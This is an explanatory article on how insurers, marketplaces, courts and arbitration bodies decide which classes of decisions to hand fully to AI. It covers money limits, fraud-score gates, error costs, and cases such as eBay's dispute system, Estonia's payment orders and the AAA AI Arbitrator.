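# How organisations choose which decisions to hand fully to AI

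## What it means to hand a decision fully to AI

Insurers, banks, online marketplaces and public offices decide very large numbers of similar cases, such as whether to pay a claim, refund a buyer or stop a payment. Staff used to make nearly all of these decisions, with software to help them. Many organisations now let an AI system decide certain kinds of case alone, while people handle the rest. An organisation that uses AI in this way is the *deployer*, as distinct from the company that built the system. The deployer chooses which kinds of case the AI decides alone.

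*Full automation* means that the system's decision takes effect with no person looking at the case first. Insurers and payment firms have an older term, *straight-through processing*, for a case that runs from filing to outcome without human handling. Deployers mostly decide whether to use full automation for whole groups of cases at once. A *decision class* is a set of cases that the deployer defines in advance and routes the same way, such as theft claims under $500. A *gate* is the rule that determines whether a case gets an automatic decision or goes to a person.

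A decision is handed fully to AI when no person reviews it before it takes effect, even if the program making it is crude and tightly bound by rules. Surveys tend to ask about autonomy instead, which is easily confused with this. In 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, asked firms about AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions as well as produce text. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions. Only 2% of them had agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules. A firm whose agent pays every claim that meets a written rule, with nobody checking the claim first, would be in the 46%, even though it has handed those decisions fully to AI. It is unclear how many of the 46% use agents this way, since the most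 common agents were for office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also reports a figure of 2% for fully autonomous decision-making, but as a share of AI uses, not of firms, so the two figures can't show that nothing changed in two years. A low average is also compatible with heavy automation in one area. The insurer Allianz, for example, fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

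### Advice, signature and appeal

Allianz also runs two arrangements that people often mistake for full automation. In one, an AI tool called Insurance Copilot flags factors that a claims handler might miss and recommends a course of action. Allianz says the handler then verifies the information and makes the final decision.

Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025, goes a step further. It handles claims for food that spoils in storms and other natural catastrophes. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents do the work from coverage check to fraud detection, and a person makes the final payout decision. This is *draft-and-sign review*, in which the AI drafts the decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. The American Arbitration Association uses the same arrangement for its AI Arbitrator, whose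 draft awards need a human arbitrator's approval.

Human sign-off formally separates a decision drafted by AI from one handed fully to it, but how much difference it makes in practice depends on the reviewer. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which examined the future of AI in retail finance for the FCA, warns that oversight can weaken when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. If a reviewer approves every draft in a few seconds, the process is close to full automation, although the reviewer can still stop a bad decision before it reaches anyone. Keeping the sign-off may also take less time than one would expect. Nemo cut handling time for claims under A$500 from around seven days to less than one, with a human still making the decision.

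An automatic decision that people can appeal to a human is harder to classify, but under the definition above it is full automation with a remedy added. An *appeal* is a request for someone to review a decision after it is made. A deployer may describe this arrangement as human oversight, but the reviewers see only the cases that someone contests.

Mills classifies the same arrangements by the human's role, on a five-step scale: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant receives recommendations and decides, which corresponds to AI advice. An approver authorises what the AI has prepared, which corresponds to draft-and-sign review. An observer watches outcomes while the system acts within limits set beforehand. The scale has no step for appeal, which is reasonable because the person who hears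 an appeal plays no part until the decision has been made.

### One claim through a gate

Take an invented case. A thief steals a woman's phone on a train. The phone is worth $340, and that evening she files a claim in her insurer's app. A typical gate might run like this:

1. The software checks that the claim is complete: policy number, date and place of the theft, proof of purchase, police reference. If the receipt is missing it asks her for one, and nothing happens until she sends it.
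2. It matches the claim against the policy. She had cover on that date, the policy includes theft outside the home, and the phone is the one she insured. The policy carries a $50 excess (the part of any loss that the customer bears), so the payout would be $340 − $50 = $290.
3. It compares the claim with the amount limit. This insurer pays automatically up to $500, so $340 passes. A $900 phone would leave for a claims handler at this point, however plain the theft.
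4. A model trained on past claims produces a fraud score between 0 and 1, from such things as the age of the policy and the number of earlier claims. Hers is 0.07. The insurer has set the cut-off at 0.20.
5. Every check has come out in her favour, so the system pays $290 within minutes. At a score of 0.24 it would have passed the claim to a handler before any decision, which is *escalation*.

A gate may also contain a *confidence threshold*, the minimum estimated probability of being right that the system needs to decide alone. Here the threshold could apply to reading the receipt. If the photograph is blurred and the software estimates only a 70% chance that it read the price correctly, a person reads it instead.

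Project Nemo has much the same chain. Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims* lists coverage checks, weather verification (whether there was a storm), fraud screening and payout calculation, after which a human adjuster decides on the payment. The same checks could be used in a fully automatic process, so the difference lies in whether a person makes that last decision.

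The invented claim went smoothly, but suppose the policy had lapsed a week before the theft. The system could refuse the claim itself or refer it to a handler. A refusal is an *adverse decision*, one that refuses, reduces, delays or takes away something the person asked for or had. A deployer that is happy to automate the $290 payment may well not want to automate the refusal.

### The decision behind the decisions

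Months earlier, someone at the insurer had chosen the two numbers, $500 and 0.20, that determined the outcome of that woman's claim and thousands of others. Nobody there made a separate decision about her claim on the night.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20,000 phone claims a year pass the first three checks, and 1,500 of them score between 0.15 and 0.20. If a manager lowers the cut-off to 0.15, those 1,500 claims go to handlers, who spend 500 hours on them at twenty minutes each. If 30 of the claims are fraudulent and the handlers catch every one, the insurer saves 30 × $290 = $8,700, or about $17 for each hour of handling. A handler probably costs more than that, so on money alone the manager leaves the cut-off where it is, without having seen any of the files. This calculation leaves out the interests of the 1,470 honest claimants, who benefit because they would otherwise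 have waited days.

Handing a decision fully to AI can also spread errors more widely. While a careless handler affects only their own cases, a badly placed cut-off produces the same mistake in every similar case until someone notices and changes it.

Handing a decision fully to AI may change little where staff already follow a script, as they often do in large organisations. eBay made roughly this argument in 2015, when it confirmed that algorithms settle some disputes between its buyers and sellers. According to *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, published by ChannelX, a trade publication for online sellers, eBay said that the algorithms follow the same process as a customer service agent and would reach the same outcome. ChannelX partly agreed, saying that a human tied to inflexible rules is little better than a machine. That seems right where a script already dictated the result,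 because the deployer made the important choice when it wrote the script. But a person reading a file can notice that the script does not fit and ask someone. Under full automation, an odd case gets that chance only if the system's designer foresaw it.

An organisation that hands a class of decisions fully to AI transfers authority over them but keeps responsibility and accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), defines delegation more broadly, as allocating a task and transferring all three with it. Mills states that financial firms stay responsible for their services even when they rely on another company's model.

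### Who gains and who loses from an error

Online dispute resolution means settling disputes over the internet, usually between a buyer and a seller on a marketplace. The two sides want opposite outcomes, so an error that hurts one benefits the other. If the system wrongly orders a refund, the seller loses the money and the buyer perhaps keeps the goods as well. If it wrongly refuses one, the seller keeps the payment for something that never arrived. The marketplace loses little either way, at least at first, but it has a commercial interest in which side stays loyal. Sellers who commented under the ChannelX article were sure that eBay favoured buyers, and some complained of rulings within a minute or so of escalating a case. These comments aren't evidence of how often the rulings are wrong, but they do show the bias people suspect when a platform sets the rules for automated decisions and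 also profits from the sales.

An insurer that uses AI to decide claims is itself a party to each case. If the AI wrongly pays a claim, the claimant gains and the insurer loses money, passing some of the cost on to other customers through their premiums. If the AI wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer keeps money it owes and the claimant bears a loss the policy should have covered. The insurer, which also sets the conditions for letting AI decide claims, therefore profits from wrong refusals, at least until the customer complains, sues or leaves.

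A *hold* is a temporary block on a payment or account while the bank checks for suspected fraud. Payments can clear in seconds, so the system usually has to act before anyone can look. When the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer cannot pay the rent and the landlord has to wait for it, while the bank loses some goodwill and the cost of a phone call. When the system misses a real fraud, the thief gains, and the customer or the bank bears the loss, depending on the reimbursement rules. Unlike the automatic outcome in the phone claim, which gave the customer money, a hold keeps customers from using their own money.

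### Which features of a task count

Of the lists that delegation research offers of what a deployer might consider, Tomašev and colleagues have the longest, with eleven task characteristics. They were thinking mainly of AI agents that hand work to one another, and some of the characteristics don't visibly affect how deployers sort claims and disputes.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Visible use by deployers |
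|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of steps and difficulty of the reasoning | Yes: Allianz speaks of simple, everyday pet claims |
| Criticality | How much harm a failure would do | Yes, usually as a sum of money |
| Uncertainty | Ambiguity in the inputs or in the chance of success | Yes: some British firms keep people for ambiguous decisions |
| Duration | Time the task takes | None |
| Cost | Expense of running the task | None |
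| Resource requirements | Tools, data access and skills the task needs | None |
| Constraints | Legal, ethical and operational limits | Yes, where a statute sets them |
| Verifiability | Difficulty and cost of checking the result | Indirect: disputes that turn on a payment or tracking record |
| Reversibility | How far anyone can undo the effects | Little stated; Mills expects it in finance |
| Contextuality | Amount and sensitivity of the background needed | None |
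| Subjectivity | Whether success is a matter of preference or of fact | Indirect, together with verifiability |

Of these, criticality is the only one that deployers publish as a number, such as the A$500 in Nemo. Researchers discuss reversibility much more than deployers do when describing their gates. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as financial trades. Mills predicts more automation for tasks that are routine and easy to reverse. Yet insurers automate small payments, even though money is hard to get back once a claimant has spent it. This is probably because a low stake outweighs poor reversibility when the deployer bears the loss. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by letting short, certain tasks of low criticality skip the elaborate safeguards.

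Other work from 2026 uses criteria that partly overlap with the list. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, uses structuredness, verifiability, consequence of error and the AI's demonstrated capability on that type of task. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) scores about 250,000 conversations with AI assistants by irreversibility, external visibility and impact, and puts 12% of them in its high-stakes tier, rising to about 24% for legal and financial guidance. Those users were asking for help, which is closer to advice than to full automation, so the figures are better evidence of what people want to use AI for than of how organisations decide what to hand over. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people accepted algorithms less readily for subjective or personally consequential activities.

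None of these lists includes whether the outcome favours the person, although that was the difference between paying the phone claim and refusing it. The lists describe a task before anyone has done it, when the outcome isn't yet known. An organisation that wants to use this criterion has to let the system reach a provisional decision before settling whether it may take effect. The lists also leave out whether the person can appeal, except insofar as an appeal makes a decision easier to reverse.

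### What outsiders can know about gates

Deployers seldom publish the criteria for which cases AI decides alone. eBay said in 2015 that its algorithms handle cases meeting "specific criteria", without naming them. ChannelX guessed at the obvious ones: no payment received, no record of dispatch, no tracking number. Allianz's privacy notices, by contrast, explain when the company may handle a pet claim fully automatically. Some secrecy is justified, because a fraudster who knows that the limit is $500 will claim $490. But secrecy can also hide a cut-off that favours the deployer over the customer.

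Outsiders therefore have to piece together what they know from arbitration bodies' procedural rules, regulatory filings, interviews with staff, statutes and lawsuits. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders in coverage disputes to demand the insurer's AI training data during discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit must hand over evidence. They argue that software built to optimise payouts may support a claim that the insurer acted in bad faith.

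Each kind of source is skewed in its own way. Companies mostly announce automated decisions that are small, fast and welcome to the customer, while lawsuits involve refusals that someone was angry enough to fight. Statutes set the limits of what a deployer may automate, which can differ greatly from what it does automate. The public rarely learns details such as the exact fraud score at which an ordinary claim stops being handled automatically.

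## Stake size: why small sums are automated first

A money limit is the easiest rule to write, because the amount is already on the claim form and needs no interpretation. Allianz built Project Nemo around claims under A$500, and the American Arbitration Association started its AI Arbitrator on low-value construction cases, though in both a person still approves the result. The usual argument for starting small is that a mistake over a small sum costs little, while a reviewer costs much the same whatever the sum. That argument is sound only if the AI makes more mistakes than the staff.

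### The cost rule

Let *c* be the cost of having a person review one case, *a* the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *h* the share people get wrong, and *L* the loss from one wrong decision. An automatic decision costs *aL* on average, since the deployer pays only for the mistakes (the software's running cost per case is small enough to ignore). A human decision costs *c* + *hL*. Automation is cheaper when

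*aL* < *c* + *hL*, which is the same as (*a* − *h*)*L* < *c*.

If the AI errs more often than people, *a* − *h* is positive, and dividing by it gives the money limit:

*L* < *c*/(*a* − *h*).

If a review costs $12, the AI's error rate is 4% and the human error rate is 2%, automation costs less for claims below $12/(0.04 − 0.02) = $600. At $600, both routes cost $24, because the AI's mistakes cost $24 and the reviewer's cost $12 plus $12 in wages. A $100 claim costs $4 by the automatic route and $14 by the human one. A $5,000 claim costs $200 by the automatic route and $112 by the human one, so the reviewer is worth paying for.

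When less than $12 is at stake, error rates don't matter, because the staff time to review a case costs more than the mistake it might prevent. Even if the AI got every case wrong and the reviewers got every case right, the limit would still be 12/(1 − 0) = $12. Above $12, whether to automate depends on the gap between the two error rates, and when that gap is small, a slight change in it moves the limit a long way.

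| AI error rate (people: 2%, review: $12) | Money limit |
|---|---|
| 6% | $300 |
| 4% | $600 |
| 3% | $1,200 |
| 2.5% | $2,400 |
| 2.1% | $12,000 |
| 2% or less | none |

Measuring the gap that precisely takes a lot of testing. If a deployer tries the AI and its staff on 1,000 cases each and finds error rates of 4% for the AI and 2% for staff, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The limit could then be anywhere from about $340 to about $2,400. If a deployer sets the limit at $500, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it calculated that figure or just picked a round number.

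The rule also assumes that the AI is equally accurate at every size of claim, but larger claims often have messier facts and attract more skilful fraud. It doesn't specify whose loss *L* is, which matters because an insurer gains when it wrongly refuses a claim.

Bad reviewers raise the limit. If tired staff approve nine in ten of the AI's mistakes, the human error rate becomes 3.6%, and with review still costing $12 a case, the limit rises from $600 to $3,000. The arithmetic is right, because ineffective review isn't worth paying for, but a deployer might do better to fix the review.

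### When the AI errs no more often than people

Suppose the AI and the reviewer both err in 2% of cases. Then (*a* − *h*)*L* is zero for any value of *L*, so removing the reviewer saves $12 on both a $50 claim and a $5 million claim, and the rule sets no upper limit on the size of claim to automate. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the saving is $12 plus 1% of the claim. A deployer that cared only about cost would then most want to automate its largest claims.

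Hardly anyone would want to start by automating decisions about large sums. A deployer with an accurate system can still defend a limit on the sums it handles, but must justify that limit by something other than the risk of error.

An unaided person may be the wrong comparison, because a reviewer working from the AI's draft might do better than either would alone. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, staff in 3% and the two together in 1%, there is again a limit on stake size, at $12/0.01 = $1,200. This depends on reviewers catching errors instead of approving them, and Mills's warning about overloaded reviewers applies here.

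Large cases are also rare, which makes the AI's accuracy on them hard to establish. A claims department may see thousands of $200 claims a year and a dozen above $1 million. An AI that got all twelve right could still have a true error rate of 20% on claims of that size. This seems the strongest reason for a limit, and it suggests the limit should rise as evidence on larger cases comes in.

A firm may also be able to absorb ten thousand wrong payments of $500 but not a single one of $5 million, a difference that average losses don't show. But people make $5 million mistakes too, so this favours human review only if the reviewer makes such a mistake less likely. Finally, customers and courts may reasonably want a named person to answer for a big decision, though that doesn't establish how large a sum should require one.

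### What eBay's software resolved

The best-known example of automating small disputes is older than today's AI. Colin Rule joined eBay in 2003 and built the dispute resolution system that eBay and its payment company PayPal used. According to Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, about 1% of purchases went wrong, which meant more than 60 million disputes a year. The disputed items ranged from a $5 magazine to a $50,000 car. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, put the usual value at $70 to $100.

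eBay had too many disputes for people to review. Rule thought that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have handled them all. Each would have had 60,000 cases a year, or about 240 every working day. eBay also could not pass the cost on to users, since few people will pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute.

The figure that made the system famous comes from a talk in Washington. The slides, Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, give more than 60 million disputes a year, "90% resolved entirely by software". It is easy to read this as 54 million rulings by algorithm. But the same slide adds that the parties resolved most cases amicably, and the stages of the process explain how both can be true:

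1. *Diagnosis.* The software asks what went wrong and supplies information. A buyer who is worried after four days may learn that parcels on that route take seven on average, and the matter ends there.
2. *Negotiation.* Buyer and seller exchange messages. The buyer starts by choosing reasons from a form, from which the software composes the opening message. eBay gave buyers no free text box at this point because a thread that began angrily usually stayed angry.
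3. *Evaluation.* If the two cannot agree, eBay or PayPal decides.

In the first two stages the software helps people reach an outcome without choosing it for them. In the third, according to Del Duca and colleagues, a Resolution Services team within customer support judged buyers' claims about missing or misdescribed goods. eBay promised an answer within 48 hours. So in 2014 staff were still ruling on contested cases where a buyer wanted money back, although by 2015 eBay was telling ChannelX that algorithms settled some disputes.

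Complaints about unpaid items were the only ones eBay handled without any staff. When a winning bidder failed to pay, the seller reported it, and the buyer had seven days to pay, say they had already paid, or decline. The seller could then give the buyer a strike, and buyers who got too many strikes in too short a time had their accounts suspended. This process handled tens of millions of cases a year, but even here the software made few of the decisions, because the seller chose whether to give the strike. The seller stood to lose only eBay's fee, about 1% to 2% of the price, or $1 to $2 on a $100 item.

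Buyers could appeal against a strike. They did not know that the software automatically granted every first appeal. Only a second appeal reached a person. Rule says that 98% of appeals were first ones, leaving a few thousand a year for staff to read (Del Duca and colleagues say tens of thousands). This fits the cost rule well, because forgiving one strike cost eBay almost nothing, so almost any staff time would have cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

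The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that software can close small disputes cheaply, but weak evidence that it can judge who is right, because Rule does not say how many of the cases were settled, dropped or decided by a ruling.

Newer claims software does assess whether a claim is valid. Shipped Suite's *Claim Auto-Approval* describes a tool that lets online shops approve delivery claims without manual review. The claim must be below a value that the shop chooses, must arrive within a set period and must be the first from that customer or email address. Further checks depend on the complaint. For a lost parcel, the courier must have marked it as lost. For a defective or wrong item, an AI model assesses the claim from the customer's photographs. A claim that fails any check goes to a person. If a complaint fits none of the listed types, the tool approves it by default once the other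 conditions hold, so the shop relies heavily on its money limit. The vendor advises shops to start with conservative limits and adjust them as results come in.

### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000. So many people asked about it that the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry called the article misleading and said the country's public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition.

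The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a short court procedure for collecting a debt that the debtor does not seriously dispute. About half of Estonia's civil cases went through this procedure, all in one department of one court. In 2022 software already generated and sent the documents, while court officials ran the procedure.

The procedure is now semi-automated, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). A creditor files a claim of up to €8,000 through the national e-File system. Software prepares the order from the information the parties supply, and the creditor can enforce it like a judgment. People still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor was properly served. The parties learn that their case is on the fast track, but the official description does not expressly mention that the first decision is semi-automated.

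In Estonia's payment order procedure, court staff remain involved and no person or machine weighs evidence, so it is far from a robot judge. The case is settled because the debtor has not objected. That may be why Estonia can tolerate a limit about eighty times the size of a typical eBay dispute.

The €8,000 limit determines which debts may use the expedited procedure, and it used to be €6,400, according to the law firm NJORD's *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure*. It doesn't divide cases between software and staff. In 2020, Chief Justice Villu Kõve used a different test when he considered what AI might one day resolve from beginning to end. In remarks quoted by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, he spoke of standard matters that leave no room for discretion, with people stepping in for disputes or appeals. Cases that meet this test can involve any sum.

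### Small for whom?

An insurer won't notice $300, but a claimant with $400 in the bank may miss the rent without it. The cost rule treats the two losses as equal. In principle, the deployer can correct this by giving the claimant's loss more weight. If a lost dollar hurts the claimant five times as much as it hurts the insurer, the loss becomes 5*L*, and the limit in the earlier example falls from $600 to $120. In practice, the deployer seldom knows what a claimant has in the bank, and asking would be intrusive. It can instead make a cruder adjustment by class of claim, setting a lower limit for sickness benefit, where most claimants are likely to be short of money, than for phone insurance.

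People also care about small sums for reasons other than need. Rule writes that the dollar amount is "usually not an accurate barometer of passion" among disputants. Someone who feels cheated out of $40 may want a hearing more than the money.

But delay also does the most harm to the people who need the money most. If human review takes a week and automatic payment takes a minute, a low limit meant to protect poorer claimants makes them wait for rent money. When the AI errs less often than staff, giving extra weight to the claimant's loss strengthens the case for automation, because each avoided mistake counts five times as much. The objection is therefore strongest where the AI is less accurate than staff, and the right response there is a lower limit. Greater accuracy offers less to claimants who want a hearing, because it doesn't mean anyone has listened to them.

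### One fault, many cases

A marketplace that decided 1 million disputes a year, each worth $80, and got 2% of them wrong would make 20,000 wrong decisions and misdirect $1.6 million. Lawyers and probably a committee would review a single dispute over that amount, but nobody would look at any of the 20,000, because each is far below any sensible limit for human review.

Reviewing every case at $12 each would cost $12 million and prevent at most $1.6 million of errors. The cost rule already counts all of those errors, so their total alone is not a reason to reject it.

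A limit on the size of each case does not cap the total loss when many errors share a cause, as software errors often do. If errors were independent, a 2% error rate would produce about 20,000 mistakes every year, give or take a few hundred. Suppose instead that a system normally errs in 1% of cases but has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a bad update that makes it wrong in about half of them. Its long-run average is still about 2%, so the cost rule gives the same limit as before. In the bad year, though, roughly 500,000 people get the wrong decision, and $40 million is misdirected.

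Estonia's payment orders had a shared fault of this kind. When a lender sues a consumer, the court has to check that the lender followed the rules on responsible lending. The short procedure involves no evidence, so the court had nothing to check. Kalamees and Sein (2020) had observed that businesses could also escape scrutiny of unfair contract terms quite easily, because the court need not ask for evidence. In 2025 the courts agreed to stop handling consumer-credit claims this way for the time being. "We're just creating more debtors," Kai Härmand, head of the civil division at Harju District Court, says in ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*.

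Estonia's Supreme Court reports that payment-order cases fell by 34% in a year, while consumer credit came to make up 34% of ordinary civil actions (Riigikohus, 2026). Stopping new orders left the old ones in place. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, the Õiguskantsler, gave an opinion on a bankruptcy in which three payment orders and a default judgment had become final with no sign that a court had made the consumer-law checks. The dispute was whether those debts could go straight onto the list of creditors' claims or needed checking first.

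All of these payment orders were within the money limit, and lowering the limit would have exempted only the larger debts. The fault was in the procedure, not in any AI, and would have been there even if officials had typed each order by hand.

The best defence of automating small sums is that a uniform process makes a fault shared by many cases easier to find and fix. Checking a random 2,000 of the marketplace's disputes would cost $24,000 and turn up about 40 errors. If most of them involved the same courier, someone would notice. eBay's dispute data similarly showed that buyers and sellers kept quarrelling over who paid for return postage, so eBay changed the form that sellers used to list their goods. Rule reports that disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter.

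Sampling works less well for rare faults. A fault that affects 1,000 of the million cases would appear in the sample about twice, which is easy to mistake for chance. A deployer can add a second limit that covers the whole class of decisions. If the system's total payouts or refusals in a day move outside their usual range, it stops deciding alone until someone has investigated. At 2% wrong, the marketplace makes about 55 mistakes a day, so a month's delay in finding their cause costs about $130,000. For small sums, detecting faults quickly probably matters more than the exact figure in the gate.

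### Claims just under the limit

A cheat who knows the limit can also split a large claim into smaller ones that fall under it. With a limit of $600, a false claim for $1,100 can become two claims for $550. The cost rule treats the AI's error rate as fixed, but a known limit attracts the cases that the AI gets wrong, so the error rate rises after the limit is introduced.

An organisation can estimate how much fraud would cancel the savings from automating claims below a limit. If it automates 100,000 claims a year below $600, averaging $200, then by the earlier figures it saves $12 in review and loses $4 in extra mistakes on each claim, a net saving of $800,000. About 1,360 invented claims at $590 that staff would have caught would cancel that saving. That is fewer than 1.4 for every hundred claims, so the saving could disappear if people learned about the limit and exploited it.

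Rule's experience at eBay suggests that word does spread. As soon as a system went live, some users looked for ways to exploit it. Some sellers completed a sale, kept the money and then reported the sale as cancelled so that eBay would refund its fee. eBay then required the buyer to confirm the cancellation. This remedy was cheap and needed no staff, but it depends on a second person who has no reason to join in the lie, and an insurance claim usually involves no such person.

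Random checks deter little fraud if cheats who get caught merely go unpaid. If a person reviews one in twenty of the claims below the limit, a false $590 claim is still worth $560 on average. Getting caught would have to cost the cheat more than $11,000 to make the claim a losing bet. Random checks are mainly useful for estimating how much fraud there is. Unusually many claims between $550 and $600, with a dip just above, would also suggest fraud, though some will come from honest people who trimmed a $620 claim to get paid faster, which saves the insurer money.

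Limiting what one person can gain works better than keeping the limit secret, and a limit that is safe only while secret is probably too high. Shipped Suite's tool approves only the first claim from a customer or email address, so a cheat gets one easy payout before a person reviews the next claim. New email addresses are free, so a shop that also matched delivery addresses or payment cards would be harder to fool. eBay's automatic forgiveness of first strikes works the same way. Rule has since described it in print, but it is hard to see how anyone could profit much from knowing about it, because a buyer can use it only once and staff handle a second appeal.

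### Harm without a price

Del Duca and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain what eBay's guarantee covers. A phone bought on eBay has a faulty battery and starts a fire that damages the house and burns the buyer, the buyer's wife and their two children. The buyer can get the price of the phone back by complaining that it was not as described, but has to go elsewhere, for instance to court, over the burns and the damage to the house. A system that sorts disputes by the amount claimed would class this as a routine dispute over the price of a phone.

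Del Duca and colleagues regard the restriction as good design, and it does answer part of the objection. If a system can award only the purchase price, and its decision leaves the injury claim untouched, then the decision is a small one, because a wrong refusal would cost the family only the price of a phone. But the complaint also warns that other phones of the same model may catch fire, and a refund issued within minutes could close the file before anyone has read that warning. A search for words such as "fire" or "injury" would flag many such complaints for human review, whatever the amount.

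Other disputes involve no specific sum. An eBay buyer with too many strikes lost their account, which could mean lost income for a professional buyer. Volume buyers complained that the original three-strike rule was unfair because they made so many purchases, and eBay changed it to count strikes over a period of time.

Car sellers on eBay sold so few vehicles that one bad review stayed on the front page of their profile for a long time and could cost them thousands of dollars in lost business. Some buyers exploited this by threatening a bad review unless the seller threw in something extra. From 2005 eBay developed a review scheme in which outside evaluators, rather than software, judged whether the feedback was fair, for a filing fee of $130. The fee discouraged sellers from contesting every bad review, and it meant eBay paid nothing for the human judgment. A seller who expected to lose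 thousands would readily pay $130, but almost nobody would pay that over a $70 parcel. Rule also gives a reason for using people that had little to do with the amount at stake, which is that the evaluators needed to know about the details of the sale and about car repair.

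## Case type: standard disputes decided on documents

eBay's car sellers needed evaluators who understood car repair, and no money limit would have picked out that need. Deployers therefore sort cases by type as well as by size. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers private disputes, chose the cases for its AI Arbitrator largely this way. In arbitration, two sides agree to accept a binding decision, known as an *award*, from someone other than a court. The AAA opened the AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025 to construction disputes that had only two parties and turned entirely on documents, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

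A "suitable type of case" can mean at least seven things. These properties often occur together, as in a claim for an unpaid invoice, but each provides a different assurance and fails for different reasons.

| Property | What it should guarantee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete written record | Everything that matters is in the file | A phone call nobody wrote down, or a forged page |
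| Few parties | Each side can answer everything said against it | The firm really at fault is absent |
| No witness whose credibility matters | Nobody has to work out who is lying | One side denies signing a document |
| Settled rules | The same facts lead to the same result | An unusual contract term |
| Little discretion | Only one result is lawful | A contract that calls for a "reasonable" price |
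| Many past decisions | Developers have examples for training and testing | The past decisions contain mistakes |
| Checkable outcome | Someone can find out whether the decision was wrong | The only check is another person's opinion |

A dispute is easier for an AI system to decide when the record is complete, there are few parties and no testimony is disputed, because the system has fewer facts to establish. Settled rules and little discretion also help, because they leave fewer choices to make. A deployer also needs past decisions and a checkable outcome to tell how often the system gets such cases wrong, though these don't make the cases easier to decide.

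A dispute decided on documents can still be hard. Two engineers may write opposite reports on why a floor cracked, and someone has to choose between them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel counts weighing evidence and judging a witness's credibility among the tasks that need human judgment. The AAA's case type removes live witnesses but leaves plenty of evidence to weigh. The best reason for excluding witnesses may be that a hearing lets one side ask questions the other has not prepared for, and a process built on written submissions has no equivalent. Reading faces may have little to do with it, since people don't do that very well either.

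### From filing to award

The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, and its web page *AI Arbitrator* together describe the process:

1. The claimant files online, agrees to the rules and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the AAA returns the $2,500, and a case that was bound for AAA arbitration anyway goes through the ordinary process.
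3. The claimant sends in its arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days. A counterclaim costs another $2,500 and can add a further round.
4. The AI summarises both sides' claims, evidence and legal authorities. The parties comment on the summaries.
5. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and a party can object.
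6. The AI sets out the key issues and analyses them, with the arbitrator editing and giving feedback. It then drafts an award with brief reasons. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft.
7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AAA describes the AI's part in this draft-and-sign review in different ways. Under Rule R-2, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", while the web page describes it as mainly an analytical and summarising tool. In an interview that the AAA published as *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Zach Abramowitz suggested that such a dispute is "essentially resolved by AI". Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, answered "Yes, but", and described the people involved at each stage. How far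 the AI decides these disputes in practice depends on how often arbitrators change its drafts, a figure the AAA could publish without identifying anyone.

### The claimed savings

The AAA advertises awards that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper than in its ordinary process. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, gave the same figure for speed and "35% or greater" for cost. Those numbers came from early testing, and in March 2026, four months after the launch, the system had reportedly not yet produced an award. The AAA now calls them "early results" on its page but doesn't give the number of cases, so they are weak evidence of speed and cost in real disputes.

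Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the AAA's estimate that case time can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40–50%. But under the rules, a case without a counterclaim can take 45 business days (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 5), or 63 calendar days, plus the time for comments on the summaries. To get an award within 30–45 days of filing, the parties therefore have to make their submissions well before the deadlines.

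The arbitrator has only the last five of those 45 business days. If the AAA removed the arbitrator and let the AI's draft take effect at once, the parties would get their award at most about a week sooner and save whatever part of the $2,500 goes to the arbitrator.

If the 35–45% saving refers to the $2,500 fee, the ordinary process would cost roughly $3,850 to $4,550. The lower price still rules out small disputes. The National Law Review reported a $25,000 limit on claims, although the 2026 rules contain none. Someone owed $25,000 would pay a tenth of it to file, and someone owed $5,000 would pay half. Nobody would pay the fee over an $80 dispute of the kind marketplaces settle by the million, although those disputes are often more standard than any in construction.

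### From construction to commercial cases

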